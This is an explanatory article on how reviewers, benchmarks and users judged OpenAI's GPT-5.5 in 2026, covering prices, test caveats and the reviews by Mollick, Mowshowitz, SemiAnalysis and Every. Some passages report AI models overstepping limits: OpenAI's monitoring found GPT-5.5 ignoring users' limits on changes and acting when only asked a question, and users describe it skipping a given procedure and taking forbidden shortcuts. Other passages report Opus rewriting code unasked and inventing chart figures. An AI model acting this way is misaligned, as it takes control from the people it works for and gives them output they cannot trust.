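# The reception of GPT-5.5 by reviewers and leaderboards in 2026

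## What was GPT-5.5, and how do people judge a new model?

GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, developed it under the codename Spud and released it on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. Paying ChatGPT users got it first. Developers could build it into their own software from the next day through OpenAI's API (application programming interface). OpenAI wanted to finish adding cybersecurity safeguards before opening that access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-5.6, on 26 June 2026 in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, and now steers developers to GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its GPT-6 models, for most reasoning work.

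OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), that a user could give the model a "messy, multi-part task" and leave it to plan the work, use tools and check the result. The company reported the largest gains in coding, computer use, office work and early scientific research. It also said that GPT-5.5 produced text as fast as GPT-5.4 and needed less of it to finish the same programming job. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded at the press briefing that there were now so many releases that people probably found them hard to tell apart.

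OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a new base model, which was one reason to expect more than a routine update. Developers produce a base model by pretraining on a very large body of data. They then use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems, and a last round of training shapes its behaviour for users. Several releases can share one base. Brockman described these stages before the launch in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published in full as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and called Spud "a new base" that drew on about two years of research. Sources disagree about which earlier model was the last to have a new base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* names GPT-4.5, while a developer's blog post, I Like Kill Nerds' *GPT-5.5 Spud Doesn't Quite Have the Big Model Smell* (2026), names GPT-4. OpenAI's launch announcement did not discuss the subject. A new base could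 make a large or small difference to users.

### Versions, tokens and prices

Three products carried the name GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself is the reasoning model, which appeared in ChatGPT's menu as GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that runs extra computation in parallel before it answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. OpenAI meant Pro for hard problems, and some requests took several minutes. On 5 May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced GPT-5.5 Instant as the new default in ChatGPT for everyone, including free users. Someone who tried "GPT-5.5" on a free account that month was therefore most likely using Instant, not the model that reviewers had tested in April.

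OpenAI charges developers by the token, a unit of text that comprises a few letters or characters, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements* (2026) explained. Input tokens are what the developer sends to the model, and output tokens are what it generates. These were the standard prices per million tokens in April 2026:

| Model | Maker | Input | Output |
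|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | $30 | $180 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | $2.50 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $5 | $25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $2 | $12 |

The price of the plain model had doubled, but Pro still cost the same as the previous Pro version, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* listed at $30 and $180. Willison's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) records Google's figures, which apply to requests of under 200,000 tokens.

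Per-token prices are a poor guide to what a task will cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Companies also split text into tokens differently and sometimes change how they do it. Anthropic kept its prices the same when it released Claude Opus 4.7, but the new version can turn the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, according to the company's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

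Most of the variation comes from reasoning. Before GPT-5.5 gives its visible answer, it generates reasoning tokens to break down the problem and try out approaches. Developers cannot read these tokens through the API but pay for them at the output price. OpenAI told developers that the number of reasoning tokens can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. At $30 per million, 500 tokens cost 1.5 cents and 50,000 cost $1.50.

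A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this the model does. GPT-5.5 has the levels none, low, medium, high and xhigh (extra high), and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the model's reference page, gives medium as the default. OpenAI advised developers to use xhigh only if their own tests showed a clear benefit. However, OpenAI ran its models at xhigh for the scores in its launch announcement, so those scores come from a slower and more expensive setting than the default.

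### The rivals, and the software around a model

Reviewers mostly measured GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released a week earlier as its strongest model for the general public. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been available since 19 February, in what Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls a public preview. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but limited access to it because of its skill at cybersecurity. Only about 50 partner organisations had it in early April, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most people who judged whether GPT-5.5 was the best model could not try Mythos.

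Most programmers use these models through a harness, the software that gives a model files and tools and lets it work through many steps. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that progress no longer depended only on the model, but also on how the harness supplies context and what actions it allows. OpenAI's harness for programming is Codex, and Anthropic's is Claude Code. A programmer who tries GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code is comparing the harnesses as well as the models.

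The difference can be large. On CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, Anthropic raised its score for the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 66.6 to 73.8 after changing the settings of its harness but not the model. That 7.2-point gain is nearly as big as GPT-5.5's 8.7-point lead over Opus 4.7 on the same test in OpenAI's figures.

### What each kind of evidence can show

People could judge GPT-5.5 from four kinds of evidence: OpenAI's own scores, tests by outsiders, blind votes by users, and reviews by people who had worked with the model.

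On the day of release, a company usually publishes its new model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OpenAI opened its announcement with a short table in which GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on all seven tests that listed a score for both. A much longer set of results at the end of the page included 20 tests with scores for both models. GPT-5.5 led on twelve of them and Opus 4.7 on eight. One of those eight was SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, on which Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

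Even the SWE-Bench Pro result was open to dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026) reported that OpenAI had pointed out Anthropic's own finding of signs of memorisation in some of the tasks. A model trained on a problem and its solution may recall the answer instead of working it out. Anthropic said that when it excluded the suspect problems, its new model kept its margin over Opus 4.6, but that does not show whether the model would also have kept its lead over GPT-5.5.

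Comparisons between companies are also less reliable because each company chooses its own settings. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with thinking switched off. OpenAI's table lists scores of 69.4% for Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5 at the xhigh setting. If OpenAI took the lower figure from Anthropic, part of the 13-point gap may come from the difference in settings.

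A company's benchmark table is more reliable when it compares a new model with the company's previous one, since the same people can test both in the same way. OpenAI reported very uneven gains from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On a test of finding several pieces of information in extremely long texts, the score rose from 36.6% to 74.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it rose from 73.3% to 85.0%. But it rose only from 83.0% to 84.9% on GDPval, which covers office tasks from 44 occupations, and from 54.6% to 55.6% on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools. Users who do different work could therefore form opposite opinions of the upgrade.

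Readers still need to check whether test conditions changed from one announcement to the next. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on a simulation of telephone-company customer service. In April, this time without adjusting the prompts, it reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 98.0% for GPT-5.5. The new model was 5.2 percentage points above GPT-5.4's April score but 0.9 points below its March score.

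The scoring rule can matter just as much. OpenAI began subtracting points for length on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because longer answers have more chances to earn credit. The adjustment moved GPT-5.1 from first to last among the five models OpenAI compared.

Launch announcements also include customer praise, which deserves little weight because the company selects it. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and published a handful of their comments. Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, called GPT-5.5 "noticeably smarter and more persistent" than GPT-5.4. A week earlier, he had called Opus 4.7 "a very impressive coding model" on Anthropic's page.

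When outsiders test a model, its maker can't choose which results to show, and a good tester gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions. The usual problem is that these tests are small. Amp, whose coding agent can run on models from different companies, tested GPT-5.5 at xhigh on 102 of its own programming tasks. The model passed 55, or 54%. A different set of 102 similar tasks would probably have produced a slightly different score, since some sets happen to suit a model better than others.

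A confidence interval expresses how far chance of this sort could have moved the result. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 102, the margin of error is just under 10 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 44% to 64%. If a rival had passed 60 of the tasks, or 59%, it would rank above GPT-5.5 on a leaderboard, a published ranking of models, but the two could easily be equally good. Comparing them task by task can narrow the uncertainty, but not by enough here. Suppose the rival had solved every task that GPT-5.5 solved and five more. If two equally good models differed on five tasks, one of them would solve all five about one time in sixteen. Amp would have needed roughly 2,400 tasks to bring the margin down to 2 points.

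The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for an unsuitable harness, a low effort setting or tasks unlike the reader's own work. Amp concluded more broadly that GPT-5.5 was a better coding agent than GPT-5.4 but did not make every task cheaper.

Blind votes measure which answers people prefer. On Arena, formerly called LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models by an Elo-type score. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Because the names are hidden, a company's reputation cannot influence the vote, and the requests come from users instead of a fixed list. However, a voter may favour a wrong answer that reads well. A preference between two replies is also weak evidence of how well a model would do a programming job that takes an agent an hour.

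Reviews can cover what a score leaves out, such as how much correcting a model needs or whether it makes changes nobody asked for. In a review on I Like Kill Nerds the day after the launch, a developer wrote that GPT-5.5 changed only what needed changing, whereas Opus 4.7 had started restructuring half a file unasked.

OpenAI had looked at similar behaviour on a larger scale. It had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue recorded coding sessions by its own staff from the same points, and used an automated monitor to flag misconduct. Nearly all the misconduct flagged was minor, but GPT-5.5 ignored users' limits on what it could change more often than GPT-5.4 did, and more often took action when the user had only asked a question. These results don't contradict the blogger, who was comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, but someone who read only the blog would have expected a more obedient model than OpenAI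 found.

Impressions and measurements also differed on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the Bank of New York, tested GPT-5.5 for some weeks before its release and told Goldman that its resistance to hallucination was really impressive. But Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that ranked the model narrowly first overall, found hallucination to be a notable weakness, The Decoder reported. The bank was judging answers to its own questions, and may well have seen the improvement it described.

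The other difficulty with reviews is that many appear within hours or days of a release. I Like Kill Nerds said that new models feel magical for about two weeks before their flaws begin to show. The developer left open the possibility of a follow-up post in May admitting that the first impression had been wrong.

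## Why did Ethan Mollick call GPT-5.5 a big deal?

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor at Wharton who studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education. He had early access to GPT-5.5 and published his review, *Sign of the future* (2026), in his newsletter One Useful Thing on launch day. He called the model "a big deal" for three reasons: it showed that AI was still improving rapidly, it was "just plain good", and even so, the frontier of AI ability remained jagged.

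The last reason sounds more like a complaint. Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI does some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, in a pattern that people can't predict from how hard the work seems to them. He didn't explain in the review why this made GPT-5.5 important, but *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, suggests an answer.

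Mollick argued there that a small weakness can stop AI from taking over a whole job. In one of his examples, researchers used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical studies on a question. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and did about 12 years' worth of work in two days. However, it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a human expert still had to deal with them. When an AI company fixes such a weakness, all the work it was blocking can suddenly become possible.

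Mollick was responding to the more optimistic idea that AI will improve so fast that even its weakest abilities exceed anyone's and its unevenness stops mattering. GPT-5.5 was a chance to test this, because if a much stronger model still had odd gaps, people would still be needed to find and fill them. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which Mollick said AI is unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to work out where it can be trusted.

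### The harbour town

Mollick's first test was a coding challenge. He asked a range of models to simulate in 3D how a harbour town might evolve between 3000 BCE and 3000 AD. The simulation had to look beautiful, give the user some control, and be procedurally generated, meaning that the program builds the scene from rules instead of an artist placing each house. The oldest model was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest was GPT-5.5 Pro. He also tested Kimi K2.6, which he considered the best model with freely downloadable weights.

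Mollick put all the results in an online gallery for readers to try. He wrote that only GPT-5.5 Pro had modelled a town that evolved, while the other models just replaced old buildings with new ones. GPT-5.5 Pro finished in 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

This is the review's best evidence of improvement, because it is the only large test for which Mollick reported what other models did. But the evidence is about GPT-5.5 Pro, which on launch day OpenAI offered in ChatGPT only to customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. A reader who tried GPT-5.5 on the cheaper Plus plan would have been using a different product from the one that built the town. The prompt also didn't define "evolution", so a model that replaced the buildings era by era had arguably done what Mollick asked.

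Mollick named four of the models he tried and did not say whether Claude Opus 4.7 was among the others. That comparison would have been interesting because the media company Every found in its own review that GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7 on spatial composition and ambitious prototypes, and a harbour town that changes over 6,000 years calls for both. Pro may have done better than the plain model Every reviewed, but Mollick's review doesn't show whether it did. He kept using the prompt and later shared a gallery of 20 models with the comment that it was a "fun, oddly useful AI benchmark", according to PulseAugur's *AI Benchmark Tests 3D Simulation Generation of Evolving Harbor Town*.

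### The academic paper

The second test used Mollick's own research. He had studied crowdfunding in the early 2010s and still had hundreds of anonymised data files that he had never written up, in a mix of statistical, spreadsheet and Word formats. He gave them to GPT-5.5 in Codex and asked it to sort them, come up with an interesting new hypothesis, test it "in sophisticated ways" and write an academic paper with a literature review and proper formatting. He then had GPT-5.5 Pro comment on the paper and passed those comments back to Codex. The process took four prompts, and he never edited the text.

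Mollick reported that all the literature and statistics were real. He objected, as a journal reviewer might, that the hypothesis wasn't very interesting and that the advanced statistical methods had not removed standard concerns about causation. Data about past crowdfunding campaigns are prone to this problem. For example, if campaigns with a video raise more money, the video may have persuaded people to give, or more capable founders may be more likely to make one. A statistician can adjust only for the differences between founders that were recorded.

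Mollick wrote that he would have been very happy with the paper as a second-year PhD project. At the end of the review he called it "a near PhD-quality paper", which is looser and more flattering, since a good second-year project is far from a finished doctorate. The earlier description is more reliable because he gave it alongside his specific criticisms.

Mollick was better qualified to judge this test than the other two. It also illustrates his point about jaggedness. The paper had no obvious errors, so a reader who didn't know the field could easily have missed that its main idea was dull.

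### The roleplaying game

For the third test, Mollick asked Codex to create a tabletop roleplaying game like *Dungeons & Dragons*, with its own fantasy world and all the rules and tables needed to play. He also told it to simulate players trying the game and to revise the rules in response. This single prompt produced an attractively laid-out, illustrated 101-page PDF.

Mollick found the setting novel and thought the rules appeared to make sense. He didn't report that anyone had played the game, and he put "playtested" in quotation marks. Simulated players can expose some problems, such as a character who wins every fight, but they are less useful for finding out whether people understand the rules or enjoy the game.

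The writing was the weak part. It had faults that Mollick had seen in every generation of AI fiction: complicated ideas that came to nothing, characters who all spoke in the same clipped way, too many ornate sentences, and a character called Mara. One of the metaphors was "weather and architecture are the same argument at different speeds". In an interview with Sana Labs, he suggested that AI fiction suffers partly because companies train models to be too nice, so nothing bad ever happens to the characters.

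This weakness outlasted GPT-5.5's time as a leading model. In October, Mollick still described AI as "quite a bad long-form writer" in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026). By November, he thought that simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main issue and that the remaining gaps were mostly in taste and judgment (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). When he asked Anthropic's newest model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first built an accurate but joyless website and identified the problem only after he complained. The dull hypothesis in April's crowdfunding paper was an early example of this gap in taste and judgment.

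### How much of this was the model?

Mollick tells readers to think of AI as three connected things. The model is the underlying system, such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. The app is the product people use it through, such as the ChatGPT website or Codex. The harness, in his narrower use of the word, is only the tools the model can use and how they connect to it. He had introduced the distinction in a February guide, arguing that people could now hand AI whole tasks instead of chatting with it, according to the extract in beSpacific's *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*.

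He thought OpenAI had improved all three. Any of those improvements could have produced a better result, so the review is harder to read as a verdict on GPT-5.5 alone.

A separate image model made the pictures Mollick praised, so they are not evidence about GPT-5.5. That model illustrated the roleplaying game and passed his long-running "otter test", in which he asks for an otter using wifi on an aeroplane. This time he got a gallery of otter paintings in the styles of Klimt, Monet and others, with readable labels. He said the images would have been impossible a few months earlier, but in December he had praised an otter picture from Google's Nano Banana Pro for having coherent words and no major misspellings.

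The crowdfunding paper relied on several tools and on data Mollick had spent years collecting. GPT-5.5 did the analysis and writing, Codex let it open the files and run code, and GPT-5.5 Pro critiqued the draft. Mollick said the results were especially impressive after that critique, so GPT-5.5's first draft was presumably weaker. The harbour town came more directly from a model, since Mollick could use GPT-5.5 Pro only on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5.4 Pro, the model it was compared with, used the same kind of extra computation.

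Mollick could have tested what the new model added by giving GPT-5.4 the same files and prompts in the same version of Codex. Dan Shipper, the head of Every and another early tester, made a similar comparison. He had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. He then gave the broken version to both models to see whether either would produce the same sort of rewrite. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, only GPT-5.5 did. This is a single case that OpenAI chose to publicise, but it is better evidence of the difference between the two models than the paper or the game.

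### How much can the verdict bear?

Mollick chose the tasks, judged the results himself and knew which model had produced them. He doesn't mention repeating any of the three tests. One success proves that a model can do a task, but it is little evidence of how often the model will succeed.

Some of his results are more informative than that, because they have many parts that could have gone wrong. If a model invented 5% of its references, each independently of the others, a list of 40 would be entirely real only about 13% of the time. Mollick didn't say how many references the paper had or how he checked them, but a literature review whose references are all real is better evidence of reliability than one attractive simulation.

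Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, now considered GPT-5.5 a competitive choice himself. But in *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* (2026), he noted that Mollick saw a major leap forward but did not compare the model with Opus "for these or other tasks". If Opus 4.7 could have produced an equally good paper and game, GPT-5.5 had brought OpenAI level with Anthropic without extending what AI could do.

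This objection affects only some of what Mollick said. GPT-5.5 could be a very good model, and AI could be improving quickly, even if Opus 4.7 was better. The objection matters much more for any claim that GPT-5.5 was the best model available. Mollick did not claim this about the plain model in his review, but the aggregator gentic.news reported a separate post in which he recommended GPT-5.5 Pro as the best for hard problems. To support that recommendation, he would have needed to compare it with Opus.

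Mollick's claim that progress had not stalled has held up well, mostly because of evidence from other sources. In October he cited estimates by METR, which measures how much human work an AI can do from one prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. The figure rose 255-fold, from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026. METR then said it could no longer measure the newest models accurately with its existing methods.

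Mollick had gone further in April and said the gains appeared to be accelerating. A single release can't show that, and his later descriptions of the data aren't quite consistent. In June, in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, he wrote that METR's measure and others like it were growing at "a better than exponential rate". In October he called the gains on METR's measure "startlingly regular". If the doublings come at regular intervals, each one adds more hours than the last, but the growth rate stays the same. The evidence for continued fast progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for acceleration.

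### Does early access make the review less trustworthy?

OpenAI chose the nearly 200 partners that could use GPT-5.5 before its release. A company has a reason to pick people who are likely to be enthusiastic. Reviewers may also want to be invited again, since early access lets them publish on launch day, when interest is highest.

Mollick stated that he takes no money from OpenAI or any other AI lab, and that OpenAI had not seen his post in advance. If so, his review is more independent than the customer praise in the launch announcement. He may still have wanted to keep his access, and his statement doesn't show how OpenAI chose its testers. Because he was writing from early access, he didn't know all the details of the launch, and he apologised in advance for any errors. He also didn't say what his experiments would cost at the new, higher prices.

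But early access did not guarantee a good review. Andon Labs, which tests how well models run a simulated vending-machine business, also had early access and ranked GPT-5.5 below Opus 4.7 in the single-player version of its test. There is little sign that Mollick favoured OpenAI. He later had early access to two Anthropic models and praised both at least as warmly.

Mollick has also praised many other new models. He wrote in the GPT-5.5 review that every few months a new model arrives, he runs his tests, and something that was impossible becomes easy. If that is true of most major releases, readers can't use it to judge whether GPT-5.5 was a larger step than usual. His choice of subject may be slightly more informative, since his list of posts for the spring has an entry for GPT-5.5 and none for the launch of Opus 4.7. He may have considered OpenAI's model more important, or simply have had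 it early enough to write about.

### What he recommended by the summer

Mollick found a better model within seven weeks. On 9 June he reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable, the first publicly available model in the powerful Mythos class. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, published on One Useful Thing, he wrote that it considerably outperformed "basically every other public model" he had used.

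The new tests were considerably harder. Mollick asked for an interactive map of how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time, which no model he had tried before could make. Fable had other AIs work on the research and collected data on more than 2,200 flights. It also spent nine and a half hours building software that researchers can use to compare human and AI judgments. The academic writing test is roughly comparable to April's. GPT-5.5 had needed four prompts and a critique from Pro to write the crowdfunding paper. Fable needed one prompt and one piece of feedback to write what Mollick called the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. He still found its abilities uneven and its prose odd.

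Mollick's case for Fable had the same limitations as his case for GPT-5.5. He again had early access, set his own tasks and graded the results, and he published no side-by-side test of the two models. Any doubts about his enthusiasm in April therefore also apply to his June ranking.

In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, with Sol as its strongest version. Mollick wrote that Sol and Fable had "opened a large gap with the next-best AIs". Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* quotes him as adding that, for any work where better intelligence matters, "those two models are your only choices". His advice ruled out GPT-5.5 for demanding work, although nothing suggests that it had become worse at the tasks he admired in April.

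Such quick turnover was normal. By Mollick's count in October, twenty models had held the lead since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, an average of about seven weeks each. His recommendations changed nearly as fast. Willison (2026) noted that Google's Gemini, one of Mollick's three main choices a year earlier, had dropped off the list.

On 23 July, three months after the GPT-5.5 review, Mollick published *An opinionated guide to which AI to use to do stuff* in One Useful Thing. He recommended GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus and Fable for serious questions, such as a second opinion on a medical or legal matter, and did not mention GPT-5.5.

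## Did GPT-5.5 make OpenAI competitive with Anthropic again?

Mollick's review barely compared GPT-5.5 with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz made that comparison the main subject of his review in late April. He wrote that, except for narrow tasks such as web search, GPT-5.5 was the first non-Anthropic model he had considered competitive since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. He would now choose it for some purposes but not others, and he did not call it the best model.

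Mowshowitz used GPT-5.5 when he could specify a request well and only wanted the right answer. He used Opus 4.7 for conversation, for the kind of work people do in Claude Code, and when he wasn't sure exactly what he wanted. Finding the fault that makes a program crash, for example, is a well-specified task because anyone can check whether the crashes have stopped, while designing an app people will enjoy is much more open-ended.

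He relied on his own experience and a large collection of other people's reactions, mostly posts on X. The collection covers far more kinds of work than Mollick's three tests. However, people who post about a new model are not a random sample of its users, and few say how often they tried a task or what they compared the model with.

### OpenAI had already come back in March

Mowshowitz had already written in March, in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, that GPT-5.4 put OpenAI "back in the game". Until then, he had felt that Opus 4.6 dominated OpenAI's models for all but narrow uses. He had also started putting his more substantial questions to both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, though he hadn't found it worthwhile to consult GPT-5.2 in the same way.

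This is hard to reconcile with what Mowshowitz wrote in April. If GPT-5.4 was useful for most substantial questions, GPT-5.5 was not obviously the first competitive model outside narrow tasks. The two reviews are more consistent if he was using two standards. A weaker model can still be useful for a second opinion if it makes different mistakes, but a competitive model is one he would ask instead of Claude. He didn't draw this distinction himself, but it matches the change in his habits. In March he was asking both models the same question, and in April he was picking one according to the task. He also hadn't coded with GPT-5.4 when he reviewed it.

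Even so, April was a smaller change than "the first time" suggests. In the same review, Mowshowitz described GPT-5.5 as like GPT-5.4, "only more so".

Other reviewers disagreed about when OpenAI had caught up. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) of GPT-5.4 had the headline "OpenAI is Back". Before GPT-5.4, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had always given up on OpenAI's coding agents because of small failures, such as a botched operation in git, which programmers use to track code changes. He found that GPT-5.4 no longer had those problems. But in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) said that OpenAI's models had been worse than Anthropic's for nearly all agent work until GPT-5.5 arrived, seven weeks after GPT-5.4.

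Praise from individual users doesn't settle whether GPT-5.5 made OpenAI competitive again. Eleanor Berger, one of the users Mowshowitz quoted, said in March that GPT-5.4 left no reason to use Claude for coding. In April, Berger reported never wanting to use anything but GPT-5.5, at least until the next leading model. Berger had therefore already favored OpenAI for coding before GPT-5.5, though someone who read only the April comment might have thought the new model had won over a Claude user.

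### Mowshowitz's poll

Mowshowitz also asked his followers which models they were using. They favoured Claude over GPT by roughly two to one, both for coding and for other work, which was similar to the result just after GPT-5.4 came out. Equal numbers reported moving to Claude and to GPT.

He presumed that his followers were biased in favour of Claude, but that the bias stayed about the same over time. The poll is therefore poor evidence that Claude was twice as popular in general, but it is more useful for detecting change, and it showed little. The shift had looked larger in March, when 40% of the respondents who chose GPT for coding said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4.

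Mowshowitz thought the equal switching suggested that GPT's share was somewhat higher than his other polls indicated. He didn't explain why, but arithmetic supports him. If 200 people use Claude, 100 use GPT, and a tenth of each group switches to the other, Claude loses 20 people and gains only 10. The two numbers would be equal if the groups were the same size, or if Claude's users were less likely to switch.

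On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had affected nearly all Claude Code users at some point since early March. According to Kan and colleagues, one of the bugs lasted from 16 to 20 April, the first days of Opus 4.7. Some of the people who moved to GPT that month may have left because of bugs in Claude Code rather than a weaker model.

### Why users called GPT-5.5 too literal

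The most common complaint in Mowshowitz's collection, which helps explain how he divided his work, was that GPT-5.5 often did only what a request literally said. People rarely write down everything they want. A programmer who asks for a new settings page may not mention that it should match the rest of the app and work on a phone. Users call it "inferring intent" when a model supplies these missing requirements. When GPT-5.5 didn't, critics said, the user had to notice what was missing and write a more detailed request.

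A user called bayes, who tests every new model, found GPT-5.5 smart and fast in Codex but said it failed to infer intent in obvious places where Claude would have succeeded. Padraig X. Lamont called it by far the most intelligent model when he gave it clear constraints, but still preferred Opus for much of his less certain work. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon agreed that the model was "still mid at inferring intent" and followed instructions literally. The admission carries more weight than another user's complaint because roon had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in OpenAI's product.

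The mathematician Daniel Litt liked the literalness. He had once asked GPT-5.2 in Codex for "line-by-line" comments on a draft, and it commented on every line. Most people would find this excessive, but a mathematician might need it, since one wrong line can ruin a proof. Litt had noticed the behaviour more in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5.4. In reply, roon called it a trade-off and pointed out that the model sometimes did nothing without a direct command, which would be a bad trait in an employee.

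Programmers disagreed about GPT-5.5's tendency to make small changes to code. The developer at I Like Kill Nerds had praised it for changing only what needed changing. An engineer at SemiAnalysis thought it was too conservative, which sometimes left its fixes incomplete. Kan and colleagues now treat the words "narrow fix" in its output as a signal to check the work. A small change is ideal if the user has identified the whole problem, but it can leave the cause in place if they have described only a symptom.

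Literalness and laziness, which Mowshowitz discussed together, are different faults. When David Fendrich gave GPT-5.5 a custom brainstorming procedure, it ignored the procedure and answered immediately. A model that was merely too literal would have followed the steps. Bayes also said GPT-5.5 took shortcuts after being told not to. These reports are closer to OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.5 ignored users' limits more often than GPT-5.4 did.

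Not everyone had these problems. Rory Watts said that GPT-5.5 understood intent and rarely made obvious mistakes, and another user was pleased that it tested its work end to end without being told to. Opinions about GPT-5.4 had been just as divided. In March, Mowshowitz quoted one user who said it inferred intent intelligently and another who said it took people extremely literally. We can't tell from his collection whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than its predecessor at inferring intent.

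A user called sdmat said that GPT-5.5 would describe the perfect approach to a problem when asked, but wouldn't use it when the same problem came up during a task. Sdmat blamed limited post-training, the training that comes after the base model, and expected OpenAI to fix this in GPT-5.6 within a month or two.

### How SemiAnalysis began using both

SemiAnalysis describes in more detail how a whole team changed its habits. Before GPT-5.5, nearly all its engineers used Claude Code to plan and write software. They used OpenAI's models only on the ChatGPT website, for research, and through other companies' products, such as Cursor's bug finder.

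After several weeks of testing GPT-5.5 before its release, most of the engineers were switching between Codex and Claude. Some would have Claude plan a new application or feature and build a first version, then move to Codex for difficult problems or bug fixes. One engineer liked how much of the existing code Codex read before changing anything, whereas Opus 4.7 often skimmed it and started editing. Another used Codex to review colleagues' code, look for bugs and write documentation.

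Kan and colleagues illustrated the difference with a real task, asking GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard for the firm's data on AI chips. They gave both models an existing dashboard as an example. Opus copied its homepage, which linked to every tab, almost exactly, while GPT-5.5 in Codex left the homepage out. The team was sure that Codex would have made one if the prompt had mentioned it.

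However, GPT-5.5's figures were much more accurate, although neither model got everything right on the first attempt. Opus invented many of its numbers and put Nvidia chips in charts meant for TPUs, which are Google's chips. Omitting the homepage made GPT-5.5 look less perceptive, but that mistake was probably less harmful, because a missing page is easier to notice and fix than a plausible but false number.

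This was a single job, and it used the Claude model before Opus 4.7. The engineers had early access to GPT-5.5 but not the same access to Opus 4.7. They considered Opus 4.7 only a small improvement, so using it might not have changed the result much. The team joked that it was famous for promoting Claude, which makes its praise for GPT-5.5 more persuasive than praise from a long-standing OpenAI customer.

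SemiAnalysis blamed Codex for holding OpenAI back. Many SemiAnalysis engineers liked to run Claude in a faster, more expensive mode with a context window of up to a million tokens, and to start a session on a laptop and continue it on a phone. They could do both in Claude Code but neither in Codex. Kan and colleagues concluded that OpenAI needed to add features faster to win more users, even if GPT-5.5 was the better model. They also argued that people care more about how Codex compares with Claude Code than about how the models compare on their own.

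Other users also combined the two companies' models. The policy analyst Dean Ball used GPT-5.5 in Codex for research code and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code for apps and utilities. He preferred Opus for restructuring drafts and handling citations, but used GPT-5.5 Pro and a Google model as research chatbots. Another user suggested talking only to Opus and having it write very explicit instructions for Codex. This avoids GPT-5.5's main weakness, inferring what a person means, by leaving most of that work to Opus.

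### Every's tests

Every ran a more formal comparison on launch day using its Senior Engineer Benchmark, which measures how well a model can rewrite a badly built, AI-generated codebase as an experienced engineer would. According to Every's *Vibe Check* of GPT-5.5 (2026), the model scored 62.5 out of 100 on its best run, while Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s at a similar reasoning level. Human senior engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s.

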